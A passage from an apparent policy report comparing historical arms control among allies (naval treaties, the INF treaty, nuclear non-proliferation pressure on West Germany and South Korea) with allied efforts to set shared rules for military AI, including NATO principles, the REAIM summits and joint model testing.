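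The two sides probably would not have agreed to abolish the whole class of intermediate-range missiles if only one of them had modern ones. NATO's deployment probably did more to determine the terms of the treaty than to persuade Moscow to negotiate. An alliance that copied the dual-track decision could deploy its missiles and get no treaty if it faced a leader more like Gorbachev's predecessors.

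The treaty also revived the fear that had led to the deployment. According to a paper published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, the treaty had little military importance but shook NATO badly. Many West Germans believed that the United States was abandoning them, while their allies wondered whether West Germany would become neutral. The paper described the treaty as a catalyst for this quarrel rather than its cause, because American and West German interests over nuclear weapons had been diverging for years. Nuclear weapons with ranges below 500 kilometres remained, and in a war many of them would have exploded on German soil. When the United States and Britain proposed to modernise some of them, the West German government resisted, and the end of the Cold War soon made the plan pointless.

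None of this stopped the superpowers from reaching an agreement. Snyder had argued in 1984 that they could make concessions to each other more easily than the great powers of 1914 could, because they had less to fear from losing an ally. Before 1914, Grey could not make concessions to a rival as freely.

### What the limits depended on

The treaties of 1922 and 1987 dealt with weapons that governments could count. A battleship took years to build in a known shipyard, and a government either had missiles of a particular type or did not. Before 1914, the powers worried most about how quickly an enemy could mobilise. That depended on railways, reserves and conscription rules together, so a treaty could hardly have set a single ceiling for it. AI is more like mobilisation than battleships, because a company can copy a model in moments and improve it without changing anything visible from outside.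 Advanced chips and large data centres are easier to count, but counting them would not show how carefully their owners test what they build.

A limit also needs a way to catch cheating. The Washington treaty had no inspectors. Each government reported the size of its new ships, and the others relied on attachés and spies to check. This worked fairly well for the number of battleships but poorly for their weight. Germany, under its later agreements with Britain, declared the battleship *Bismarck* at 35,000 tons when it displaced more than 41,000. The 1987 treaty allowed inspections for thirteen years, and each side stationed inspectors permanently outside one of the other's missile factories. Abolishing the missiles also made checking easier, because finding even one after the deadline would prove a violation.

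Allies were more likely to accept a limit when they helped make it. Japan lost its alliance in 1921, but it took part in the negotiations and gained a new treaty and a promise about American bases. France had no part in the naval agreement of 1935. In August 1987, the last major obstacle to the missile treaty was West Germany's 72 older Pershing missiles, which carried American warheads. Chancellor Helmut Kohl agreed to scrap them, so the superpowers' agreement depended on a junior ally's consent. Consultation did not end West German fears, but it gave Bonn a role in the agreement. If Washington and Beijing agreed to slow down AI without first consulting Tokyo or Seoul, they might restrain each other while giving American allies a new reason to build their own systems.

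## When have allies been kept from building a weapon they wanted?

The treaties of 1922 and 1987 limited weapons that the signatories already had, but some patrons have kept an ally from acquiring a weapon at all. The best evidence comes from nuclear weapons, where each ally that gives up its programme leaves one fewer state in the race.

American protection did not stop allies from wanting the bomb. In *Atomic Assurance*, Lanoszka (2018) counts about thirty states that considered nuclear weapons after 1945, more than half of them on the American side. By the 1970s, five of fourteen NATO allies had considered them, against one of the seven Warsaw Pact members. This comparison overstates how well Soviet protection worked, because the Soviet Union controlled its allies more tightly and had fewer rich and technically advanced ones. Still, Britain and France were the only American allies in NATO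 that acquired the bomb.

### What West Germany wanted

In 1954, West Germany promised not to make nuclear weapons on its own territory, as part of the settlement that restored its sovereignty and brought it into NATO. The promise did not cover weapons made in another country. In November 1961, Chancellor Konrad Adenauer told President Kennedy that the promise would hold only as long as circumstances stayed the same.

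Adenauer had feared a change in circumstances since the mid-1950s. The Eisenhower administration planned to rely more on nuclear weapons, which were cheaper than soldiers. A 1955 NATO exercise simulated a nuclear war on allied territory, with an estimated five million or more West German casualties. In July 1956, the *New York Times* reported that America's most senior military officer wanted to cut the army by a third. Adenauer complained to Dulles that Europe was losing confidence in the United States, and predicted in a letter that autumn that American troops would leave Germany within four years. The troops stayed, but by the end of 1957 West Germany was working with France and Italy on a secret project to develop nuclear weapons.

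Lanoszka thinks reports of troop cuts pushed Adenauer into this project. In his view, allies trust soldiers more than promises of nuclear protection, because foreign soldiers based in their country would help resist an attack and draw the soldiers' own government into the war. Before the First World War, the French general Ferdinand Foch said that France needed only one British soldier, and that "we would take good care that he was killed".

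The project lasted about six months, until Charles de Gaulle cancelled it in June 1958, soon after he returned to power in France. West Germany's only known attempt to develop a bomb ended because of a French decision, not American pressure.

Afterwards, West Germany hedged by resisting early drafts of a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons and building up a civilian nuclear industry that could have supported a weapons programme. According to a 1966 American intelligence estimate cited by the National Security Archive, West Germany could have produced enough fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that explodes) for a bomb within two years. The political scientist George Quester calculated in 1970 that its power stations would soon be able to make enough plutonium for 200 bombs a year.

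Some historians doubt that West Germany wanted its own bomb. The Wilson Center's *Strategic Gossip* criticises studies that treat joint allied projects as a sign of national ambition, or that combine West German intentions in the 1950s with an industry that emerged a decade later. In 1963, American intelligence found no plans for an independent West German weapon. If West Germany would never have built one, the United States had nothing to restrain. The evidence better fits a government that wanted to keep the option open than one that had decided to build.

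### What Washington promised and threatened

Eisenhower had no objection to a West German bomb, according to the Wilson Center's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and the German Nuclear Question*. Kennedy objected and supported a substitute called the Multilateral Force, a fleet of nuclear-armed ships with crews from several NATO countries. He told the Soviet foreign minister that one purpose of the fleet was to make it harder for the Germans to demand their own weapons.

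West Germany was the only ally that really wanted the fleet. Britain wanted to keep control of its own weapons, de Gaulle thought the plan would tie Europe more closely to the United States, and the Soviet Union denounced it as a way to give Germans the bomb. President Johnson quietly dropped it around the end of 1964. NATO instead created the Nuclear Planning Group, a committee in which members without nuclear weapons could discuss nuclear plans but not decide them.

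Kennedy also considered a threat. In September 1962 he told the British defence minister, but not the Germans, that if West Germany began a nuclear weapons programme, the United States would have to reconsider keeping forces in Europe and might have to "haul out". The clearest warning to a West German came in February 1968, when Johnson's national security adviser, Walt Rostow, met Rainer Barzel, a leading member of the governing Christian Democrats. Rostow said that if West Germany refused to sign the new treaty and built its own nuclear weapons, it would "tear apart the Alliance" and might be destroyed before it could defend itself.

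Washington meanwhile wanted West Germany to cover the cost of the American troops protecting it by buying American weapons, and hinted that the troops might leave if it did not. In the first year of a 1964 agreement, West Germany paid only $267 million of the $1.14 billion it had promised. Its leaders either did not believe the threat or thought the money mattered more, which is a reason to doubt that a similar threat decided their nuclear policy.

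### Why West Germany signed

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in July 1968. It required member states without nuclear weapons to promise never to acquire them and to accept inspections of their civilian nuclear plants. According to the Wilson Center's *The Federal Republic of Germany and the NPT, 1967-1969*, an American diplomat had reported in 1967 that not one of West Germany's 50 or 60 top politicians and officials supported the treaty. Critics called it "a Versailles of cosmic dimension", after the hated peace treaty of 1919. Franz Josef Strauss, the finance minister and a former defence minister, was ready to break up the governing coalition over it.

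An American document published by the National Security Archive suggests another reason for their reluctance. The Soviet Union opposed German reunification, and many in Bonn did not want to permanently give up access to nuclear weapons without some progress toward it.

Soon after Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968, Chancellor Kurt Georg Kiesinger asked the foreign ministry what would happen if West Germany did not sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its diplomats disagreed. The ambassador to NATO thought the alliance would be better off if the treaty failed. The disarmament commissioner expected little more than "a certain annoyance" among American Democrats.

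Hauber (1968), in *Note requested by the Federal Chancellor*, was much gloomier, predicting severe strain with the United States, "on whose protection we are relying", isolation in NATO and more pressure from Moscow. Hauber also warned about supplies for West Germany's nuclear industry, because the states that provided its fissile material were about to join the treaty and could then export it only under international inspection. Hauber concluded that the pressure to sign would last for years and that West Germany probably could not resist it without unacceptable consequences.

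The United States and the Soviet Union conceded a 25-year limit on the treaty and let European inspectors carry out the checks in West Germany, which kept Soviet inspectors away from the country's industrial secrets. The United States also accepted that a future European federation could have nuclear weapons if Britain or France belonged to it.

Kiesinger still did not sign. After the September 1969 election, Willy Brandt led a new coalition that wanted better relations with Eastern Europe. As foreign minister, Brandt had argued that the credibility of this policy depended on the treaty (*Letter, Minister Willy Brandt to Chancellor Kurt G. Kiesinger*, 1968). His government signed on 28 November 1969, and West Germany ratified the treaty in 1975. According to an American document from the time, the "absence of pressure" calmed German resistance.

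West Germany refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 but signed it in 1969. It depended on the United States just as much in both years, so dependence cannot explain the timing, though the change of government can. American protection better explains why even the governments that hated the treaty did not start building a bomb.

### South Korea and Taiwan

In 1970, President Nixon decided to withdraw a large part of the American force in South Korea and barely consulted Seoul. In response, the South Korean government began to explore nuclear weapons and later started a secret programme. After American officials discovered it, they pressed Seoul between 1974 and 1976 to stop and to ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty. South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975 and soon gave up a plan to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel.

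Lanoszka attributes this success partly to South Korea's economic and technological dependence on the United States. The programme was also still primitive and easy to stop. But the underlying fear remained. In 1977, when President Carter planned to withdraw all American ground troops, a South Korean nuclear scientist suggested that Washington offer his country the same nuclear umbrella as Japan. The American ambassador was baffled, because South Korea already had one and had American nuclear weapons on its soil. Carter eventually abandoned the withdrawal. South Korea continued to breach the inspection rules into the early 1980s.

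In Taiwan, the fear of abandonment came from Nixon's opening to China. The opening also gave Washington a stronger reason to stop Taiwan's nuclear weapons programme, which could have ruined the new US relationship with Beijing. Taiwan repeatedly evaded American pressure. One list that Lanoszka uses dates Taiwan's nuclear weapons activity to 1967–77 and 1987–88. The second effort ended after a senior Taiwanese scientist who had been informing the CIA fled to the United States in January 1988.

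The United States had already ended its defence treaty with Taiwan in 1980, so it could not have stopped the second effort by threatening to leave the alliance. But Taiwan still needed American weapons and reactor fuel.

### Threats, promises or trade

In most theories, an alliance prevents the spread of nuclear weapons by making the ally feel safe. Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, argues from the West German case that a patron may also have to threaten to abandon its ally. A state in danger can never be sure that its patron will still protect it in ten years, so it wants both the protection and its own bomb. The patron has to make it choose, by threatening to withdraw its protection if the ally builds a bomb and promising to continue it if the ally does not. The threat works only if the ally depends on the patron militarily. The theory helps explain why 12 of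 27 American clients explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War.

The political scientist Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, finds Gerzhoy's account convincing overall but sees two gaps. First, it does not specify how much reassurance an ally needs. West Germany hosted hundreds of thousands of American troops and had physical access to American nuclear weapons, yet the end of the Multilateral Force seems to have revived its interest in a bomb. Second, it does not explain why an ally that could foresee its patron's threats would start a nuclear programme. Miller suggests that West Germany did not foresee them because Washington had no reputation for punishing nuclear programmes until the 1970s.

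Lanoszka disputes the evidence. West German leaders had already decided against a national bomb before Rostow's warning. Barzel left the warning out of his written summary of the meeting for Kiesinger, who never signed the treaty. Lanoszka also cites Jonas Schneider and Makreeta Lahti, who write that the Johnson administration had chosen "patience, explanation and friendly persuasion" over harsher methods. These objections make it hard to believe that Rostow's threat produced the signature.

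Lanoszka also sees a paradox in Gerzhoy's theory. If an ally wants a bomb because it fears abandonment, threatening to abandon it should make it want the bomb more. This objection is weaker, because Gerzhoy pairs the threat with a promise to stay. Kennedy's warning over the Franco-German treaty in 1963 worked in much the same way.

Lanoszka concludes that preventing a nuclear programme is much easier than stopping one. An ally that has started building has already accepted the risks, and its patron first has to repair whatever made the ally lose trust. Promises about troops will not be very convincing if the patron has just tried to bring them home. Lanoszka thinks a patron does better to use the ally's economic and technological dependence, for example by blocking loans or reactor technology. This can hurt the programme directly without suggesting that the patron is about to leave.

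South Korea fits this argument but does not settle the dispute, because it relied on the United States for both defence and economic growth. West Germany was rich enough to resist economic pressure. Korda (2018) compares the two countries and concludes that a patron should combine reassurance with pressure, because either alone is likely to encourage hedging.

### Allies that built a bomb anyway

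Britain had worked with the United States on the wartime atomic bomb, but a 1946 American law cut off its access to nuclear secrets. Britain built a bomb anyway and tested it in 1952. France tested its first bomb in 1960. Both feared that the United States might abandon them, and neither lost American protection as a punishment.

Washington later helped Britain keep its bomb. After cancelling Skybolt, an American missile that Britain had planned to buy for its bombers, Washington agreed in December 1962 to supply Polaris missiles for British submarines. Britain, unlike France, came to need American technology to maintain its bomb. A patron that fails to prevent an ally from building a weapon can therefore still gain some influence by supplying the ally.

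The Soviet Union had less success with China. In 1957, it promised its ally a sample atomic bomb and help in building more. In June 1959, it told Beijing that it would not deliver the bomb, and in 1960 it withdrew its advisers. Soviet engineers had already helped set up much of the Chinese nuclear industry, so the refusal came too late to stop the programme, and China tested its own bomb in October 1964. The refusal also convinced Chinese leaders that they could not rely on Moscow.

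The Soviet Union's failure to restrain China made it harder for the United States to restrain Japan. China's nuclear test worried Japan's leaders, who began to examine American promises more closely. They developed the technology to make fissile material, although they did not start a weapons programme, and ratified the NPT only in 1976.

### A limit that wore away

The United States also limited South Korea's ballistic missiles. According to Defense News' *US lifts missile restrictions on South Korea, ending range and warhead limits* (2021), South Korea accepted the limits in 1979 in return for American missile technology. Yang, in *South Korea Regains Missile Sovereignty... 'Monster Missile' Emerges*, writes that Washington wanted to avoid an arms race in the region. The two governments later relaxed the limits several times. The table uses the dates and figures in Open Nuclear Network's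 *Termination of the Revised ROK Missile Guidelines*, with the circumstances of each change:

| Year | Maximum range | Maximum payload | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 180 km | 500 kg | South Korea wants American technology |
| 2001 | 300 km | 500 kg | South Korea joins an international group that restricts missile exports |
| 2012 | 800 km | 500 kg | North Korea had sunk a South Korean warship and shelled an island in 2010 |
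| 2017 | 800 km | No limit | North Korea's sixth nuclear test |
| 2021 | No limit | No limit | Summit between Presidents Moon and Biden |

Burden-sharing helped to undo this restraint. The more Washington wanted South Korea to contribute to its own defence, the harder it became to deny Seoul the weapons to do so. Carnegie Endowment (2020) reports that Seoul sought the 2012 extension to improve its ability to strike North Korea on its own. In 2021, Moon presented the end of the limits and a new deal on paying for American troops as two signs of a strong alliance, according to The Nation's *S. Korea, US agree to end missile guidelines*. This does not prove that either government traded one for the other. North Korea's weapons were probably the main reason for the changes, since the limits loosened as the threat grew.

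The limits still lasted 42 years, and South Korea's maximum range did not change for the first 22. But they applied to ballistic missiles, and South Korea also developed cruise missiles that could potentially reach 1,500 km, according to NTI's *South Korea Missile Overview*. Similarly, the navies that agreed to limit battleships in 1922 competed in cruisers instead.

### Doubts about Washington since 2025

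Fear of Russia and doubts about the United States have revived debate in Germany about nuclear weapons. New calls for German tactical nuclear weapons appeared in the press in January 2026, but a poll published a few days later found that most Germans opposed their country having its own nuclear weapons. Payne (2026), a former Pentagon official, doubts that, under present conditions, Germany will leave the NPT and build a bomb.

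Germany may be able to hedge in another way, using alternatives to the bomb that Adenauer did not have. In Engelsberg Ideas' *Germany’s new old nuclear dilemma*, the political scientist Marina Henke points out that the country is investing heavily in missile defences and conventional weapons that can strike deep inside enemy territory.

*Alliance Dilemmas Under the Trump Administration* (Ko, 2026) reports that public support for nuclear weapons in South Korea has at times exceeded 50 per cent. This figure includes support for both building a South Korean bomb and bringing back American ones, which would have opposite effects on the country's dependence on the United States. Ko links the rise in support to fear of abandonment during President Trump's first term.

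There was new reason for that fear in 2026, when the United States, during its war with Iran, reportedly moved some military equipment, including parts of a missile defence system, from South Korea to the Middle East. On Lanoszka's theory, sudden redeployments like this should increase an ally's interest in nuclear weapons. President Lee Jae-myung responded by calling for stronger national defences and for South Korea to take back wartime command of its forces from the Americans, but not for nuclear weapons.

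Washington has also begun to loosen a much older restraint. Lanoszka noted in 2018 that South Korea's agreements with the United States still barred it from extracting plutonium from used fuel. In a joint fact sheet of November 2025, the United States supported a process that would lead to South Korea extracting plutonium and enriching uranium for civilian purposes. Both technologies would also reduce the time South Korea would need to build a bomb.

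So far, American unreliability has done more to increase allied spending on conventional weapons than to increase the number of nuclear-armed states.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

The material for a nuclear bomb is scarce and comes from large plants that inspectors can find. Inspectors could also count AI chips and data centres, but would find it harder to tell what they are used for. Uranium fuel for most power stations is not enriched enough for a bomb, whereas a data centre that serves banks and hospitals could also train a military model.

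A patron would also have less time to react to an ally's AI program than to a nuclear one. American analysts thought in 1966 that West Germany would need up to two years to produce material for its first bomb, which left time to notice and object. A company with enough chips can train an AI model in months. An ally could also skip training and download a capable model that a foreign developer had published.

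Lanoszka's preferred form of pressure requires a supplier that the ally cannot replace. West Germany faced a similar situation in 1968, because all its likely sources of fissile material were about to adopt the same rules. The United States has a strong position in AI chips, but their production depends on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories, so it would need others' cooperation to cut off an ally completely. It has less control over models, since an ally that loses access to American ones can use Chinese ones or build its own. China's response to the Soviet refusal of 1959 suggests that cutting off an ally may encourage it to become independent, especially if it has already learned the basics.

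American protection could replace a West German bomb because the bomb's main purpose was to deter an attack. Protection is a poorer substitute for an AI model that an ally also wants for its economy. The NPT dealt with a similar problem by separating civilian nuclear power from weapons. By 1976, West Germany had seven working reactors, twelve under construction and the technology to make fissile material, all within the treaty. Civilian and military uses of frontier models are harder to separate, because a model that finds flaws in a company's software can also find them in an enemy's. Allies might find it easier to agree on limits for particular military uses, as Washington and Seoul did for missiles, than to give up building models.

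Public opinion also helped restrain West Germany. In 1957, leading nuclear physicists publicly rejected nuclear weapons for their country, and large protests followed. A government that wanted a bomb would have had to overcome opposition from voters and from some of the scientists it needed. Many people distrust AI, but a minister can present a national AI model as good for jobs and schools.

Restraining allies did not slow the United States' own buildup. During the 1960s, it kept adding tactical nuclear weapons in Europe while trying to keep West Germany from building any. The American ambassador, George McGhee, called West Germany "actually the third largest nuclear country in the world" because of the American weapons on its soil. Something similar could happen with AI. If allies gave up their own frontier models and rented American ones, fewer states would be in the race, but the allies'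 payments would help American companies build the next generation faster.

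## Have shared rules on AI held any ally back?

The rules that the United States and its allies have agreed for military AI since 2021 contain no numerical limits or outside inspections. By contrast, South Korea's missile guidelines set a range limit in kilometres, and inspectors visited West German nuclear plants under the NPT. The AI rules may have made some armed forces more careful, but they did not stop the United States from changing its policy in 2026.

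### NATO's six principles

NATO's defence ministers endorsed the alliance's first AI strategy in October 2021. It committed NATO and its members to six principles for the AI they develop or consider using: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Reliability and governability bear most directly on the safety margin. A reliable system has "explicit, well-defined use cases" and is tested for them throughout its life. A governable one lets people detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off. An armed force that took both principles seriously would have to make time for testing, and might have to reject a system whose makers could not explain exactly what it was for.

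The strategy leaves each member to decide how much testing is enough. It also aims to "accelerate and mainstream AI adoption" across the alliance. When allied leaders endorsed a revised version in July 2024, NATO restated the six principles and added that it was vital to use generative AI and similar technologies "as soon as possible". NATO published only a summary at the time, so outsiders could not compare an ally's conduct with the full text. Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) reported that the summary contained few details.

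The Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, which ministers set up in October 2022 with one nominee from each member, is responsible for putting the principles into practice. According to NATO, people who run AI projects for its own bodies periodically assess whether they are following the principles. National armed forces, which own nearly all the weapons, can choose whether to use the board's toolkits. The board must also avoid raising "unnecessary barriers to adopting AI at the speed of relevance". NATO does not describe the board as having any power to stop or delay a national programme.

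The board's most promising project was a certification standard, which could have worked like the common test described earlier. Work began in February 2023, and NATO (2023) expected to finish by the end of that year. The timeline in NATO's *Innovation and technology adoption* (2026), a page updated in November 2026, lists the start of this work but not its completion. The board may have finished the standard without announcing it. But NATO planned to make it binding only on its own bodies, so a supplier that failed certification could still sell to any willing national army.

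The principles may have more force where NATO members invest money together. Twenty-four members back the NATO Innovation Fund, a €1 billion venture capital fund for start-ups. Its *NIF Responsible Investment Strategy 2026* (2026) lists the principles among the fund's guides to investing. The fund can refuse to invest in a careless company, which is more than the review board can do. However, the companies that build frontier models do not need the fund's money.

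None of these documents names a system that an ally delayed, redesigned or cancelled because of the principles. This is only weak evidence that no such system exists, because armed forces rarely publish the reasons for a late project, and if engineers followed the principles from the start, there would be no delay to record.

### A declaration and three summits

The United States also promoted rules to countries outside NATO. In November 2023 it launched a non-binding declaration of ten measures. AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023) reproduces the text, which is more specific than NATO's principles in some places. Under the declaration, senior officials should oversee the uses with the most serious consequences, and operators should have enough training to avoid trusting a machine too readily. If a system keeps learning after it enters service,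 its owners should monitor it to make sure its safety features still work.

Each state checks its own compliance and releases "appropriate information" about it. By March 2024, 54 states had endorsed the declaration, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). Representatives of 60 countries met in the United States that month and planned three working groups, chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States. A state may well become more careful if it learns how to test a system from a partner in one of these groups, but a state can also endorse the declaration without changing anything.

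Two American allies, the Netherlands and South Korea, started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The table shows how support for the summits' outcome documents changed. The 2023 and 2024 figures come from *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from the Singaporean research institute RSIS, and the 2026 figure comes from a list kept by the Spanish government.

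| Summit | Document | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 45 | No | No |

The 2026 document is the most practical of the three. REAIM participants who endorsed it agreed to encourage risk assessments before deployment, testing requirements in military purchasing, audit trails and ways to report incidents. All of these measures are voluntary. Governments are to "consider" risk assessments, and to share information about their policies where consistent with national security.

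The final text left out three of the five core recommendations made in 2025 by an expert commission set up through the summits, according to RSIS: a binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue, and a network of experts to help states that lack their own. Britain and France endorsed the final text, which lacked the nuclear commitment. In 2025, no nuclear-armed state, including these two, had supported a UN resolution on the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons.

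Of NATO's 32 members, 24 appear on the Spanish list in REAIM's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026). The United States, Poland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia, Montenegro and North Macedonia do not. The list gives mixed evidence on whether exposed allies are less willing to accept limits, just as exposed allies were less inclined to free-ride during the Cold War. Poland and the three Baltic states are four of the six NATO members that share a land border with Russia, but the other two, Finland and Norway, endorsed the text, as did Ukraine, which is fighting Russia. A government can also be missing from the list for administrative reasons. In the Pacific, Australia, Japan, South Korea and the Philippines all endorsed the declaration.

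Only 35 of the 85 countries at the summit signed the declaration on the day. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026), a Reuters report from the summit, quotes the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, as saying that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma". They wanted responsible restrictions but did not want to limit themselves while their adversaries went ahead. Several delegates also told Waldersee that tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. These countries may have wanted to avoid annoying Washington or to keep a free hand in case they had to defend themselves without it. Either way, tension within the alliance seems to have made some members less willing to promise restraint.

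### Washington changes course

The American refusal in A Coruña followed a change of policy at home. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on the armed forces to "aggressively adopt" AI, according to the German Marshall Fund's *From Divergence to Cooperation*. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, announced a new Pentagon strategy to "accelerate America's military AI dominance" and build an "AI-first" fighting force, according to the Kroc Institute, a peace research centre at the University of Notre Dame. In National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, President Trump called for the armed forces to adopt frontier models faster and for the government to protect those models from Chinese influence.

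This caught European governments unprepared. According to ICDS (2026), an Estonian think tank, they had assumed that American policy would stay within shared transatlantic principles and that the AI-enabled weapons they bought from the United States would continue to comply with those principles. ICDS concludes that competition with China led Washington to cast aside many of the concerns behind NATO's strategy. ICDS wants Europe to build its own AI industry, so it has a reason to stress the break. But the German Marshall Fund (2026), which promotes transatlantic cooperation, also describes a growing disagreement over AI in targeting and autonomous operations. It adds that the United States and its allies still have no foundational standard for military AI.

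The assumption about American weapons matters most for safety. A defence ministry that trusts the seller's rules can save money by doing fewer tests of its own. If the seller relaxes those rules, the buyer has to run the tests it skipped, including on systems already in service, since a software update can change how they behave. A country with few AI engineers may be unable to do this, and would then have a smaller safety margin without having chosen it.

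Washington has kept some of its rules. *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question* (Oktenli, 2026) points to a Pentagon directive that allows autonomous weapons subject to "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that American guidance describes as deliberately flexible. The Pentagon first issued this directive in 2012, before any of the shared rules existed. NATO's principle of responsibility uses very similar words, "appropriate levels of judgment and care". The United States can therefore speed up considerably without clearly breaking the NATO principles. Europeans seem to have relied less on the text than on how earlier American governments interpreted it.

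The allies also had little to withhold when Washington changed its interpretation. In the nuclear cases, a patron could threaten to stop supplying fuel, missiles or protection. An American general who ignores the NATO principles risks some allied disapproval, and perhaps lost American sales if European buyers insist on their own tests. The American change may also be speeding the allies up. ICDS urges Europeans to deploy military AI faster, though safely, because they may have to fight without American systems.

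### Belgium, Russia and one verb

Allies have also disagreed in the UN talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. A treaty on these weapons would bind rivals as well as allies. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 members decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement.

The latest review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement on autonomous weapons or were open to negotiating one. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), Belgium was among the seven states that led the effort, while the United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing law already covered these weapons.

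Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows the draft text through the last two days of the conference. The conference began with a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. On Friday, supporters of a treaty retreated to a "framework protocol", and then to an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft still committed states to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to all three words, and by half past three "prohibitions" and "restrictions" had been removed and "negotiate" had become "elaborate". Løvold favours a treaty and blames both governments, but in this account it was Russia that held out to the end.

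The agreed text gives a group of experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft a document, and states will decide its legal status later. Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that there was no clear mandate to negotiate.

On this issue, the United States was closer to Russia than to its ally Belgium, which evidently did not persuade it. However, the conference is a poor test of whether allies can restrain the United States, because Russia would probably have blocked a treaty even if Belgium had succeeded.

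Verification would have been difficult too. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, explain that inspectors under the 1987 missile treaty measured neutrons from the warheads to distinguish the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. No comparable measurement can reveal whether an AI system will behave dangerously. Two drones could differ only in a line of software that determines whether they wait for human approval.

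Allies, unlike rivals, can show each other their code and test records without helping an enemy, but the shared rules do not require them to. Under the Political Declaration, for example, a system should be open to audit by the owner's "relevant defense personnel", which leaves out allied soldiers who may have to fight alongside it.

### Two allies and one weapon

The lack of a common rule becomes a practical problem when allied forces connect their systems. In a single strike, one country's radar may find the target, another's software may identify it and a third's drone may attack it. NATO wants these systems to work together and, in its 2022 plan for autonomous systems, expects members to "effectively manage different levels of autonomy", but the plan does not settle whose rules apply.

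Oktenli describes three allies on the same network. One requires a human to approve every attack. Another lets the machine attack by itself inside an area that commanders have approved in advance. The third treats the same attack as routine self-defence that needs no specific approval. If the machine acts within seconds, the allies have no time to settle the disagreement, and the first ally may learn afterwards that it took part in a strike its own law forbids.

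Allies' positions differ enough that shared rules could hold one of them back. Germany's 2021 coalition agreement rejected lethal weapons that operate entirely without human control and promised to seek an international ban, while the Pentagon directive permits them. NATO's expert bodies have used the phrase "meaningful human control", which the United States rejects. Even European states that agree on human control apply it differently, as the title of the Lieber Institute's *Unity in Principle, Variation in Practice* (2026) indicates.

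Leaving the decision to the commander of the operation may not work, because NATO's targeting procedures give commanders several points at which to stop and think, and autonomous systems are meant to act faster than that. It is also unclear whether responsibility would lie with the state whose weapon fired, the state whose sensors found the target, or the commander whose settings determined how much approval the network required. Oktenli points out that no one has decided in advance which it would be.

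This is a form of entrapment, but much faster than in 1914, when governments still had days to refuse. A government whose radar sends data to an allied weapon could be involved in an attack before any of its officials knew about it.

Oktenli proposes that each ally declare its rule in machine-readable form. The system would follow the strictest rule any participant had declared and record which one it applied. Allies would also rehearse their disagreements in exercises before fighting together.

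This would be a real restraint by one ally on another, but it could put soldiers at risk. Suppose a drone will hit a group of American soldiers in 12 seconds, and a German rule requires human approval, which takes 20 seconds. If the shared system follows the strictest rule, it fires too late. An American commander who expected this would disconnect the German radar, and Germany would lose its place on the network and its influence over the system. German officials who wanted to stay connected might relax their rule instead, in which case interoperability would have lowered the standard of the more careful ally.

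Allies could reduce this pressure by applying the strictest rule only to planned attacks and agreeing on a looser one for defence against incoming weapons. Many navies already let their ships fire automatically at approaching missiles. The rules would be hard to apply when allies disagree about what counts as defence. Oktenli does not think any of this has caused a crisis yet, so the argument rests on how the technology is developing rather than on a known incident.

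### Testing models together

Shared rules also exist for the civilian models on which many military systems will depend. In November 2024 nine countries and the European Union launched a network of national AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models. The countries included the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Australia, but also Kenya and Singapore, which have no defence treaty with Washington, so the network is a looser partnership than an alliance. In December 2025 its members dropped "safety" from the name and called it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

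In the group's first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1, a model from the American company Meta, and examined how small differences in method changed the results. In 2025 members tested AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, for problems such as leaking sensitive information and helping with fraud or cyberattacks. They used several languages because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may accept it in another.

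Two governments can't recognise each other's test results if the same model passes in London and fails in Tokyo because the testers phrased their questions differently. These exercises address that problem, but they were meant to improve the tests, not to decide whether a company could release a model. Meta had published Llama 3.1 four months before the network announced its first results, so that exercise could not have delayed the release.

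### Good practice or permission?

This record can be read favourably. Forces that fight together need to know how each other's systems will behave, and shared principles give them common terms for asking about this. By March 2024 NATO's innovation agency had a network of 182 test centres in 28 member countries, and in March 2026 a NATO test range in Latvia began its first testing campaign for uncrewed systems. If one ally can use another's test results instead of repeating the tests, it is easier for both to be careful. In the race model discussed earlier, sharing results in this way raised the leader's safety more than merging the programmes did. Even rules without penalties can help an official who wants another month of testing, because the official can cite a commitment that the minister has signed.

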